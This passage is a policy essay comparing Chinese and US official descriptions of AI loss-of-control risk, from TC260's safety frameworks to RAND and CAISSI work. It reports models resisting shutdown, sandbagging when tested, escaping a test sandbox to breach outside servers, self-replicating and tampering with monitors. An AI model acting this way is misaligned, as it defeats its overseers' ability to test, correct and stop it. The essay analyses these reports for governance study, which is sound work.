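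A scholar's profession is a better guide to where they locate the problem than to how worried they are. Fang locates it in training methods, Zhou in gaps in the law, and Li in American strategy. But Fang and Yang are both computer scientists who agree that AI is not conscious, and one expects agents to resist people while the other sees a tool. It is harder to tell how many of their colleagues share each view, because much of what English readers know about these debates comes from Concordia AI, which promotes AI safety and has helped the Shanghai AI Laboratory write a risk framework. Its newsletters naturally select experts who mention extreme risks, so they are unlikely to include professors who think the subject is not worth writing about.

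## How do China's official documents describe the risk?

Since 2024, Chinese officials have described loss of control in increasingly concrete terms. At first they described it as a future possibility that nobody could rule out. By September 2026 they were writing about models that had deceived testers and refused to shut down. They also call AI innovation the "first priority", and their operational rules mostly deal with more ordinary failures, such as leaked data and agents that exceed their permissions.

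### Three frameworks in three years

The change is easiest to follow in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has rewritten every September. TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 to implement Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English text from a European standards project in China.

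Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework says only that nobody can rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources on its own, replicating itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and eventually competing with humans for control. Of these, only self-awareness requires a conscious machine, since an agent with almost any goal could use more resources, more copies of itself and more power.

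In version 2.0, a year later, the drafters added a trigger for these steps. As The Straits Times summarises it, AI could make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and then acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power. When capability rises gradually, testing one model tells a laboratory something useful about its successor, but after a sudden leap the earlier results may be worthless.

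National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* followed on 14 September 2026 and names a mechanism, recursive self-improvement. The framework says in its preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It adds that people should be alert to whether the speed and direction of development will exceed what humans can predict and control, which is close to what Zheng Nanning said in Shanghai in 2025. The preface treats self-improvement as already visible and loss of control as an open question, but it contains no measurements of the acceleration.

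| Version | What speeds AI up | What the AI may do | How certain the drafters are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Not specified | Obtain resources, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power | Nobody can rule it out in future |
| 2.0 (2025) | A sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence | Obtain resources, replicate itself, seek power | It could happen |
| 3.0 (2026) | Recursive self-improvement | Take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive testers, refuse instructions | Self-improvement and some misbehaviour have begun; escape from human control is possible |

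Version 3.0 also gives examples, which it attributes to industry reports. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after a user told them to stop. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of a sealed test environment to improve their scores and entered real computer systems outside it.

The drafters name no companies, but the last example matches an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on the website of the party journal *Qiushi*, retells it for a general audience. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws. Its researchers had relaxed the models' safety limits to measure their full ability but kept them off the internet. The models used a security flaw to get online, inferred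 that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong Yan compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

### Where loss of control fits among the other risks

TC260 sorts AI risks into inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology; application risks, which come from its use; and derivative risks, which come from its wider effects. Loss of control appears under all three headings. A model that deceives testers or refuses instructions is an inherent risk, listed with hallucination. An agent that attacks a computer system while pursuing a legitimate goal is an application risk. AI that escapes human control altogether is a derivative risk, which TC260 mentions together with AI's effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics.

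TC260's scheme makes Xi's July remark about inherent and derivative risks a little easier to interpret. It covers both Fang Binxing's use of "derivative" and CAICT's, so an official who repeats Xi's phrase does not have to choose between them.

The scheme is practical because each heading has its own section of technical countermeasures. A developer can work on a model that lies to testers before anyone settles whether AI could permanently escape human control. But a real incident may fall under more than one heading. The OpenAI models had a flaw in their behaviour, used it to attack another company, and would have been out of human control if nobody had been able to stop them.

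The drafters also use *shikong* (loss of control) for much smaller events. In a passage on robots, it describes a single machine malfunctioning in a warehouse or on a production line and setting off a chain of accidents. The word's frequency in Chinese documents would therefore be a poor measure of how much officials worry about runaway AI.

### Circuit breakers and tests

Version 2.0 addresses loss of control with what Sheehan and Singer translate as "circuit breakers and one-click control", for use in "extreme situations". It also calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. It lists this first among its principles for trustworthy AI.

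An off switch works well against an AI that seeks power from inside one data centre, as long as the AI cannot tamper with the switch, but it works less well against self-replication. If an agent and each of its copies replicate once an hour and nobody notices for ten hours, there will be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies, and the switch may reach only the ones on the operator's own machines. A sudden leap in intelligence poses a different problem, because someone has to recognise the emergency before using the switch.

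In a 2025 paper that Concordia AI summarises, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested how readily agents built on 21 language models copy themselves in two situations. In one, a copy could help to monitor a sudden spike in demand on a system. In the other, the agent's own operating resources shrank. The researchers checked whether the agent saw a need to act, formed an intention to replicate, made a working copy and verified that the copy had done its job. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

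That result supports TC260's decision to list replication as a risk, because even an agent that copies itself for an ordinary reason leaves its operator with more systems to switch off. The result does not show that the models were trying to escape. In the first situation, at least, making a copy is a sensible way to keep a service running.

In version 3.0, the principle on preventing loss of control calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Its main example is the behaviour of agents. Version 3.0 also proposes studying internationally agreed rules for catastrophic AI risks. In the 48-page Chinese text, an appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up nine pages, compared with two for the general principles of trustworthy AI.

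Li Yangchun works at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft version 3.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, he describes three layers of checks: companies assess their own systems, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. If each layer independently missed a fifth of dangerous faults, together they would miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. But if a model could recognise a test and behave well during it, the layers would not be independent, and all three could miss the same fault. The drafters warn that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less valid.

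Wang Zhiwei, an official at the cyberspace regulator's data and technology centre, which also helped to draft the text, says in the same report that China still needs regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. If regulators do not yet test guardrails routinely, they probably lack a reliable way to detect a model that hides its abilities.

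### Soft law that can harden

The frameworks are soft law, so companies are not legally required to follow them. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes version 3.0 as a voluntary benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. He adds that companies can win users' trust by adopting its recommendations.

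Version 2.0 is voluntary, as is the AI Risk Management Framework of America's standards institute. Sheehan and Singer compare the two and expect the Chinese system to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster. The record so far supports them. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

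Some subjects move through this process faster than others. The finished standards Sheehan and Singer mention cover the labelling of AI-generated content, and both writers judge that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules. Circuit breakers may also become compulsory, but being included in a framework does not guarantee it.

Legislators have moved more cautiously. In October 2025 they added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, promising better ethics guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight. Concordia AI interprets the article as creating no new duties for developers. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

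### Xi's speech

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with a speech that officials have quoted ever since. He asked how humans should get along with machines that begin to think, how people can ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the gap between countries keeps growing.

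He then made four proposals, which covered, in order, openness and innovation, safety, exchange between civilisations, and better global governance. His line about keeping AI under human control is therefore part of a wider programme in which sharing the technology gets at least as much attention as restraining it. Listeners from a poorer country could reasonably have taken this as a speech about access to AI.

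The later documents borrow heavily from this speech. Framework 3.0 opens with Xi's sentence about an "unprecedentedly active period" of AI innovation, without attributing it to him. The sentence about laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response appears almost word for word in the framework and in two *Qiushi* articles, so it probably comes from the speech as well. Such repetition shows loyalty but is weak evidence of what the writers think. The framework's sentence on recursive self-improvement appears in neither article, so it is better evidence of the drafters' own judgement.

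### The security minister's essay

Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an essay on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0. He worried more about what China's opponents might do with AI than about what AI might do by itself. According to a Reuters article carried by The Straits Times, he warned that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure.

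Chen also saw a threat to Communist Party rule. He wrote that a fake video of Xi or another senior official could spread instantly and cause social turmoil, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026). He called for tighter party and government control over AI. He also predicted that countries whose algorithms find and strike targets faster would gain an advantage in war. That gives China a reason to develop military AI quickly, although one of its diplomats at the United Nations, Sun Lei, urged governments in the same month to approach military AI cautiously and avoid an arms race.

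In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, Puel (2026) takes the essay as a sign that the party is mainly worried about its hold on the political process. He contrasts Chinese leaders and technology executives, who have said little about runaway AI development, with the heads of American companies who had just called for a slowdown.

Puel is right about Chen's emphasis but generalises too far from it. Chen runs an intelligence service, so he would probably write about sabotage and subversion whatever his colleagues thought of superintelligence. A day later, TC260 published its warning about recursive self-improvement under the guidance of a different and equally official body. Concerns about subversion and loss of control can also share a remedy. A ministry that can shut down any AI system at once is better placed to stop both a runaway agent and a chatbot that criticises the party.

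### An intelligence explosion in *Qiushi*

The most dramatic warning in these texts appeared in November 2026, in issue 22 of *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the party's Central Committee. It comes from Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an article on the practical difficulties of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan first lists dangers that have already appeared, including fake recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and weapons whose errors could escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan then writes that, more alarmingly, frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*), AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and major risks to human survival could even arise.

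*Zhineng baofa* can mean an intelligence explosion or just a boom in clever products. The first meaning fits better here, because a boom in products would not give AI new goals. Earlier in the article, Qing Yuan also describes advanced agents that keep evolving by themselves, with repeated jumps in ability that existing assessment methods can hardly predict. However, the article does not explain how each generation would build the next.

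Entman's four framing functions show what Qing Yuan does with the idea.

Qing Yuan describes the risk as an AI whose goals have moved away from human expectations, possibly far enough to threaten human survival, and immediately adds that such risks cross borders quickly and that no single country can contain them. The same description covers deepfakes and cyberattacks, which puts them in the same category as an AI that could threaten human survival.

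The technical part of the cause is AI's ability to improve itself. The political part, which takes up much more of the article, consists of negotiations that last for years, overlapping international forums, weak enforcement, and "certain countries" that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. The article hardly mentions the companies that build frontier models, and a reader could conclude that the main obstacle to safety is American trade policy.

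Qing Yuan condemns countries that put their own security above that of others and shut out the developing world, but does not condemn anyone for building a dangerous system. Citing the World Bank, the article says that a few developed countries hold 87 per cent of large models, 86 per cent of AI start-ups and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. It says most developing countries are left outside AI development and have little say in the rules.

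To address the risk, Qing Yuan wants countries to develop and share tools for finding risks, tracing software flaws and detecting deepfakes. Each country should choose a style of regulation that gives industry room to experiment but sets red lines, though Qing Yuan does not say what they are. Qing Yuan also argues that richer countries should help poorer ones with computing power and training, and that rival powers, because they do not trust each other, should start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

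Qing Yuan complains that technology keeps outpacing governance, but never asks for slower development. The proposed solution is to make governance faster, so that innovation and risk control advance together. Zhong Yan had been more explicit in July, writing that the answer to the OpenAI incident was by no means to refuse to develop or use AI. He faulted the European Union for strict rules that hold back innovation and the United States for paying too little attention to safety.

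This remedy works better for deepfakes than for an intelligence explosion. Shared detection tools would help against forged videos within months. Cooperation on flood warnings might eventually build enough trust for talks about self-improving AI, but if an explosion is a real possibility, those talks may come too late. Qing Yuan concedes that joint risk assessment is hard to achieve while the great powers distrust each other, but offers no separate remedy for the most serious danger in the article.

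### How much authority does the article have?

On one reading, the article carries considerable weight. A journal of the Central Committee ranks far above a professor's blog under Alice Miller's rule that authority depends on the issuer's place in the hierarchy. The journal gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan, which suggests a pen name, and party publications have often used pen names for articles by a group or an office. On this reading, editors at the centre of the party approved the claim that AI could threaten human survival.

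A more sceptical reader could point out that Qing Yuan's article is a signed article, not an editorial or a leader's speech. Its claim about survival is one sentence, hedged with "could", in a long text about international cooperation. The claim may also have had a diplomatic purpose. China was due to host the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in 2026, with AI on the agenda, and warning of a danger that no country can manage alone is a convenient way to argue for the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

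The sceptical reading is safer for judging what Xi believes, but the sentence is still informative. The editors could have published the same case for cooperation citing only deepfakes and cyberattacks, and Framework 3.0 had already raised recursive self-improvement for a more technical audience. The article is good evidence that party writers are now allowed to discuss an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility, but weak evidence that the leadership expects one. Zhong Yan's piece is weaker evidence than Qing Yuan's because it appeared on the journal's website and not in the journal itself.

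### Rules for emergencies

On 22 September 2025, days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 issued guidelines on how companies should respond to AI emergencies. Concordia AI links them to Xi's call that April for better emergency management of AI. The guidelines cover three kinds of incident: harmful or illegal content, leaked or corrupted data, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model.

Companies grade incidents on four levels, based on the importance of the service or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security would be level 1, the most serious, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would be level 2. Companies should prepare response teams and drills, monitor their models' inputs, outputs and parameters, and contain an incident by suspending the service or retraining the model. They must also report significant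 incidents to regulators and review what went wrong.

Concordia AI notes that the guidelines never mention loss of control. The grading system would handle it badly because it measures how much damage an incident has done but not how hard it is to stop, which Stix and colleagues call persistence. Suppose an agent copies itself onto a stranger's server and does nothing else. No important service fails and no data leak, so the incident might be rated level 4, the lowest, even if nobody can find the copy. The main containment measure is suspending the service, which works only if the company still controls the model.

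The guidelines could still help in a worse emergency, such as an agent escaping, because a company that has rehearsed whom to call and a regulator that already receives reports would respond faster. TC260 could also add a question about persistence to the grading system without redesigning the rest.

### Rules for agents

The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents come closer to addressing loss of control. The cyberspace regulator issued them with other bodies, and Reuters reports that they require developers to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Recovery is important because several definitions of loss of control depend on whether people can regain control.

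Users should also keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. Framework 2.0 had asked for much the same thing eight months earlier, so here a broad principle became a more specific rule. The rule works well for an agent that books one flight, but if an office agent makes 600 small decisions a day and a person spends a minute on each, checking them takes ten hours. Most users would soon approve everything without looking, and would lose control in the passive way that Zeng Yi warned about.

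A more workable version would require human approval only for decisions that could be damaging or hard to reverse, and let the agent handle the rest. Zhong Yan's July commentary points toward this by calling for clear limits on an agent's authority and a record of its actions. Outsiders could then check whether the agent stayed within those limits. Chinese standards already let developers commission third-party safety assessments, according to Reuters, but China has not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic has advocated.

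## How do scholars at US government institutions describe the risk?

Scholars at US government institutions mostly describe extreme AI risk as a threat to national security. They ask whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and what would happen if China built AGI first. They write much less about AI that escapes human control, although three agencies issued joint guidance on that subject in October 2026.

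Scholars at US government institutions also work under a president who called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" in September 2026. An American official who warns about loss of control therefore contradicts the White House, whereas a Chinese professor can quote Xi Jinping in support.

### How closely each body is tied to the government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the closest ties to the government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, so the commerce secretary can rewrite its mandate. In autumn 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well, which raised concerns about their independence.

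The Energy Department owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one. Most of the researchers there are not civil servants, but they depend on government money, and many work on nuclear weapons. The National Academies are private bodies that Congress chartered to advise the government. A federal agency usually pays for a study and sets the question, and a committee of outside experts writes the report.

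RAND runs federally funded research centres for the defence and homeland security departments and also starts its own projects. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed AI alongside asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes because a 2022 act of Congress required the homeland security secretary to examine such risks. RAND started its work on the geopolitics of AGI on its own initiative.

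### Weapons in the laboratories and the National Academies

The national laboratories have mainly studied whether AI could help people make weapons. In 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI announced an experiment to measure how much practical help an AI model gives experts and novices carrying out harmless biology procedures. A novice who can follow a safe protocol with AI might also manage a dangerous one. Anthropic has worked with the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency on a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic reported that the filter was 96 per cent accurate in early tests.

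President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the Pentagon to commission a National Academies study, published as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The study found that AI tools could design fairly simple things, such as toxins, but could not yet design a new virus from scratch. Six months later, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the genomes produced working viruses. The researchers started from a well-known and very small virus, so their result doesn't fully contradict the study's finding, but it makes the finding less reassuring.

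In all this work, the risk is that someone will use AI to help them cause harm deliberately. This framing suits institutions that already know how to keep weapons secrets and assess who could build weapons, but have less experience with machines that do things nobody asked for.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in late 2023. Biden's executive order named three dangers from the most powerful models: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Official US descriptions of AI risk therefore included loss of control until Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

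In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as CAISI. He accused earlier officials of using national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". But the mandate he gave the centre is largely about national security.

That mandate now appears on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, with "SI" in place of the 2025 text's "AI". The centre must evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It must also check rival countries' systems for back doors and malign influence, protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation, and help the United States dominate international standards.

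The scope of the centre's work depends on how strictly "demonstrable" is read. Testers can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code, but nobody can demonstrate a permanent loss of control before it happens. A strict reading would therefore exclude the most serious version of the risk. A looser reading would include its early signs, such as an agent leaving its test environment, because those have now happened.

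The centre's priorities in March 2026 were narrower still. In slides for an advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed them as the adoption of AI across the American economy, an international environment that favours American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. The international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States helped launch in San Francisco in 2024, has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

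What the centre tests has changed less than its language. The old institute's main draft guidelines dealt with people misusing AI, and in November 2024 it formed a task force on AI and national security with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and ten national laboratories. That winter, it and its British counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, measuring the models' skill in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Skill in software and AI development is relevant to recursive self-improvement, which the 2025 mandate does not name among the risks.

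Since then, the centre has published assessments of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to NIST's list of its work. An American company can use such assessments to judge whether a Chinese model is safe to install, but they provide little evidence about how an unreleased American model behaves inside the laboratory that built it, which is where researchers who worry about self-improvement expect the trouble to begin.

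### Measuring uplift

The centre's latest project concerns "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI. On 24 November 2026 the centre asked for public comment on a draft, a request announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Suppose testers ask 200 novices to complete a laboratory procedure, half using an AI model and half using only a search engine. If 45 succeed with the model and 30 without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. This kind of trial is better evidence than giving the model a written exam, because people may fail to use the model's good advice or might have found it elsewhere.

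But an uplift trial does not vary who decides to act, which is what matters most for loss of control. Every participant has a goal, and the model helps them pursue it. A model that always waits for instructions would produce the same result as one that would start the procedure unasked. A test for loss of control has to give the model a chance to do something its operator does not want, and record how often it does.

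### RAND's study of extinction

RAND researchers have written about human extinction more directly than anyone at NIST. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon asked whether AI could kill every human being. Lathrop and Moon had also contributed to the assessment Congress required, Lathrop on AI and Moon on nuclear war.

Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They then tried to refute it by examining three tools an AI might use: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and the climate. The researchers worked through the physical requirements of each scenario and did not have teams play it out, although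 The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls these exercises war games.

Nuclear war came closest to supporting the hypothesis. If an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. There are too few weapons to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs.

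Pathogens were harder to rule out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of 8 billion people would leave about 800,000 survivors, who could in principle rebuild the species. To cause extinction, an AI would need several pathogens or some way of reaching isolated groups.

The third scenario involves gases that industry can make, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* lists climate change among the unlikely routes to extinction. That fits ordinary warming, but Vermeer takes these gases more seriously.

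To carry out any such plan, an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintain it had died. The researchers concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, but they could not rule it out, so their starting hypothesis failed.

The four conditions are demanding, but they may not be independent, which could make it more likely that all four are met. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each condition had a 10 per cent chance and they were unrelated, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. If instead an AI with the objective would work towards the other three conditions and had an even chance of achieving each, the chance of all four would be 0.1 × 0.5³, or 1.25 per cent, which is 125 times higher. RAND gives no probability of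 its own.

The study also uses an unusually strict threshold, because it considers only human extinction. A pandemic that left 800,000 survivors would not count, though it would be by far the worst event in history. The study also leaves out existential catastrophes that people would survive, such as a permanent AI takeover. Its finding is therefore good evidence against careless claims about extinction, but weak evidence that the risk of catastrophe is small.

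Vermeer favours fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety, but he does not recommend stopping AI research. Most of these measures would be worth taking even if AI never threatened anyone, which makes them easy to defend in Washington. They would do less about an AI that uses a method the team did not study.

In a later RAND paper, Vermeer considered three ways governments might respond to a rogue AI that had spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude to disable electronics, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one. He doubted that any would work well, and the first two would themselves do enormous damage.

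### RAND on AGI and national security

RAND's better-known work treats AGI as a strategic problem. In his testimony *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre (2025) asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine that a leading company had announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. Mitre directs RAND's research on global and emerging risks, and he based the testimony on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd.

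| Problem | What AGI might do | Main source of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Give the first country to build it a sudden, decisive military advantage | A rival state |
| Systemic shifts in power | Change the economic and social foundations of national strength | States that adopt AI faster or better |
| Non-experts with weapons of mass destruction | Coach amateurs through the steps of making dangerous weapons | Terrorists and criminals |
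| Artificial entities with agency | Act independently, against its makers' intentions | The AI itself |
| Instability | Draw states and companies into a race in which they misjudge one another | The race |

Loss of control is the fourth of the five problems. Mitre and Predd take it seriously and, like Fang Binxing, consider an AI that resists being switched off. But they give it no special priority, and a defence official could read the list and conclude that the other four problems come from other people.

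Mitre's opening scenario has the same emphasis. He told the senators that a million expert programmers could upset the balance between attack and defence in computer networks. Someone more worried about loss of control would ask what the programmers would do if their instructions were slightly wrong, and whether they would stop when told to.

NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises a talk in which Mitre warned that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, a crash programme to build AGI before China might protect the United States from a Chinese wonder weapon, but it would add to instability and leave less time to check whether the system obeys. Publishing a model's weights could spread power more evenly, but it could also help terrorists learn to build weapons.

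In September 2025, RAND and Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that examines the race between states. RAND also runs "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants play the senior members of the National Security Council and recommend how the government should respond to a crisis. Such an exercise can reveal, for example, that nobody knows who has the authority to shut down a data centre, but it cannot show how likely the crisis is, because the designers choose the scenario.

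Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, describe the threshold for AGI as unknown and possibly unknowable. This caution is sensible, but it fits poorly with the idea of a race, because competitors who don't know where the threshold is have no obvious point at which to stop.

### Loss of control becomes a security incident

On 16 October 2026, CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is the closest thing to an official American text on loss of control, which it calls an "SI control incident".

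An incident qualifies as loss of control if an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and if these compromise limits that its operator set to define the task or to keep people in charge. Instructions from an attacker count as instructions, so the definition would cover an agent that steals data to finish its own task but not one that steals the same data because a hacker tricked it. This separates loss of control from misuse more clearly than most official texts do.

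That definition doesn't require lasting or catastrophic harm. It would include the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, and it might include an agent that disables a monitoring tool for ten minutes. The agencies can deal with both as computer security problems without taking a position on whether AI might one day end human rule.

The practices follow the usual order of incident management, from preparation and detection to response, recovery and reporting. Companies should monitor for unexpected activity and check that the monitors work, which is important if an agent can tamper with them. Before restarting an agent, they should verify that its containment is stronger than before. They should also notify the government, affected parties and the public.

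The weak point is that companies do all this voluntarily. A company that has lost control of an agent has strong commercial reasons to call the event a software fault, and the word "significant" gives it some room to do so.

This work grew partly out of the Trump administration's policy. Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop in May 2026, quoted the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for the government to include AI in its existing emergency response plans. More than 400 people attended the workshop. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that the resulting study covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and "unintended actions". Scientists can use the last term to discuss an AI agent that disobeys without mentioning an AI takeover.

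### The White House line

The White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". It presents AI as a contest that the United States must win, chiefly against China, by removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. Under the plan, CAISI works with companies to test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

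The plan also has a short passage on interpretability and control, the study of how models work inside and how to keep them to their instructions. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and it proposes a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The reason it gives is military: a commander cannot rely on an unpredictable system when lives are at stake. The same programme could also fund researchers who are worried about human extinction.

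In summer 2026 the administration focused on hacking. On 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their systems had breached other companies, a White House official announced voluntary tests of the most advanced American models. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reports that the tests would measure hacking ability and that the official did not explain the metrics. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House had not published the testing framework, so outside scholars could not see what a model had to do to pass.

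In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI, also supported the warning. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that recent progress had led Christiano to see a meaningful risk. He spoke as a private researcher, so he was not stating a government position, but his view shows that at least one person the government chose to judge AI safety takes the danger seriously.

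A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop". Trump told reporters on 10 September that he had no concerns about extinction. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Trump worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI" and put the American lead over China at about a year. The US and China were then preparing for a summit between Trump and Xi.

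Four days later, Trump went further in a series of posts, calling the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). He grouped fears of AI with climate change and the Russia investigation. His adviser David Sacks had already blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said included former Biden officials.

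Officials were less relaxed in private. They had met almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). This planning is compatible with their public position if the guardrails concern hacking, since an official can test whether a model breaks into banks without agreeing with Coxon.

### A new name for AI

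On 29 September, Trump announced that the government would rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence". He thought the word "artificial" was inaccurate, and in the same remarks he backed industry self-regulation (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) notes that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate.

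The renaming makes official American texts harder to read. NIST now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including in the title of its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), which dates from nine years before the change. Many researchers' warnings apply only to superintelligence in the usual sense, so a government scientist who wants to give such a warning has to explain that the official term means something else. A search for the word in federal documents from October 2026 onwards will find hundreds of pages about ordinary software.

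### What Congress has asked for

Congress has gone further than the White House in asking about AGI by name. The defence authorisation act for 2026 ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess how far rival countries have got, and propose how the armed forces should adopt and oversee such systems. Its report is due in early 2027.

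Under the order, one committee has to plan for both adopting AGI and controlling it. It may find that these aims conflict, as Mitre warned. It may also spend most of its time on adoption, because some military budgets and careers depend on new equipment.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would address loss of control more directly by having the Energy Department, whose laboratories have kept dangerous technology under control for decades, test advanced models for it. Other legislators want to protect CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* supports a bill that would write the centre into law and slightly increase its funding, so that a hostile administration could not easily abolish it.

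### Does the security framing hide loss of control?

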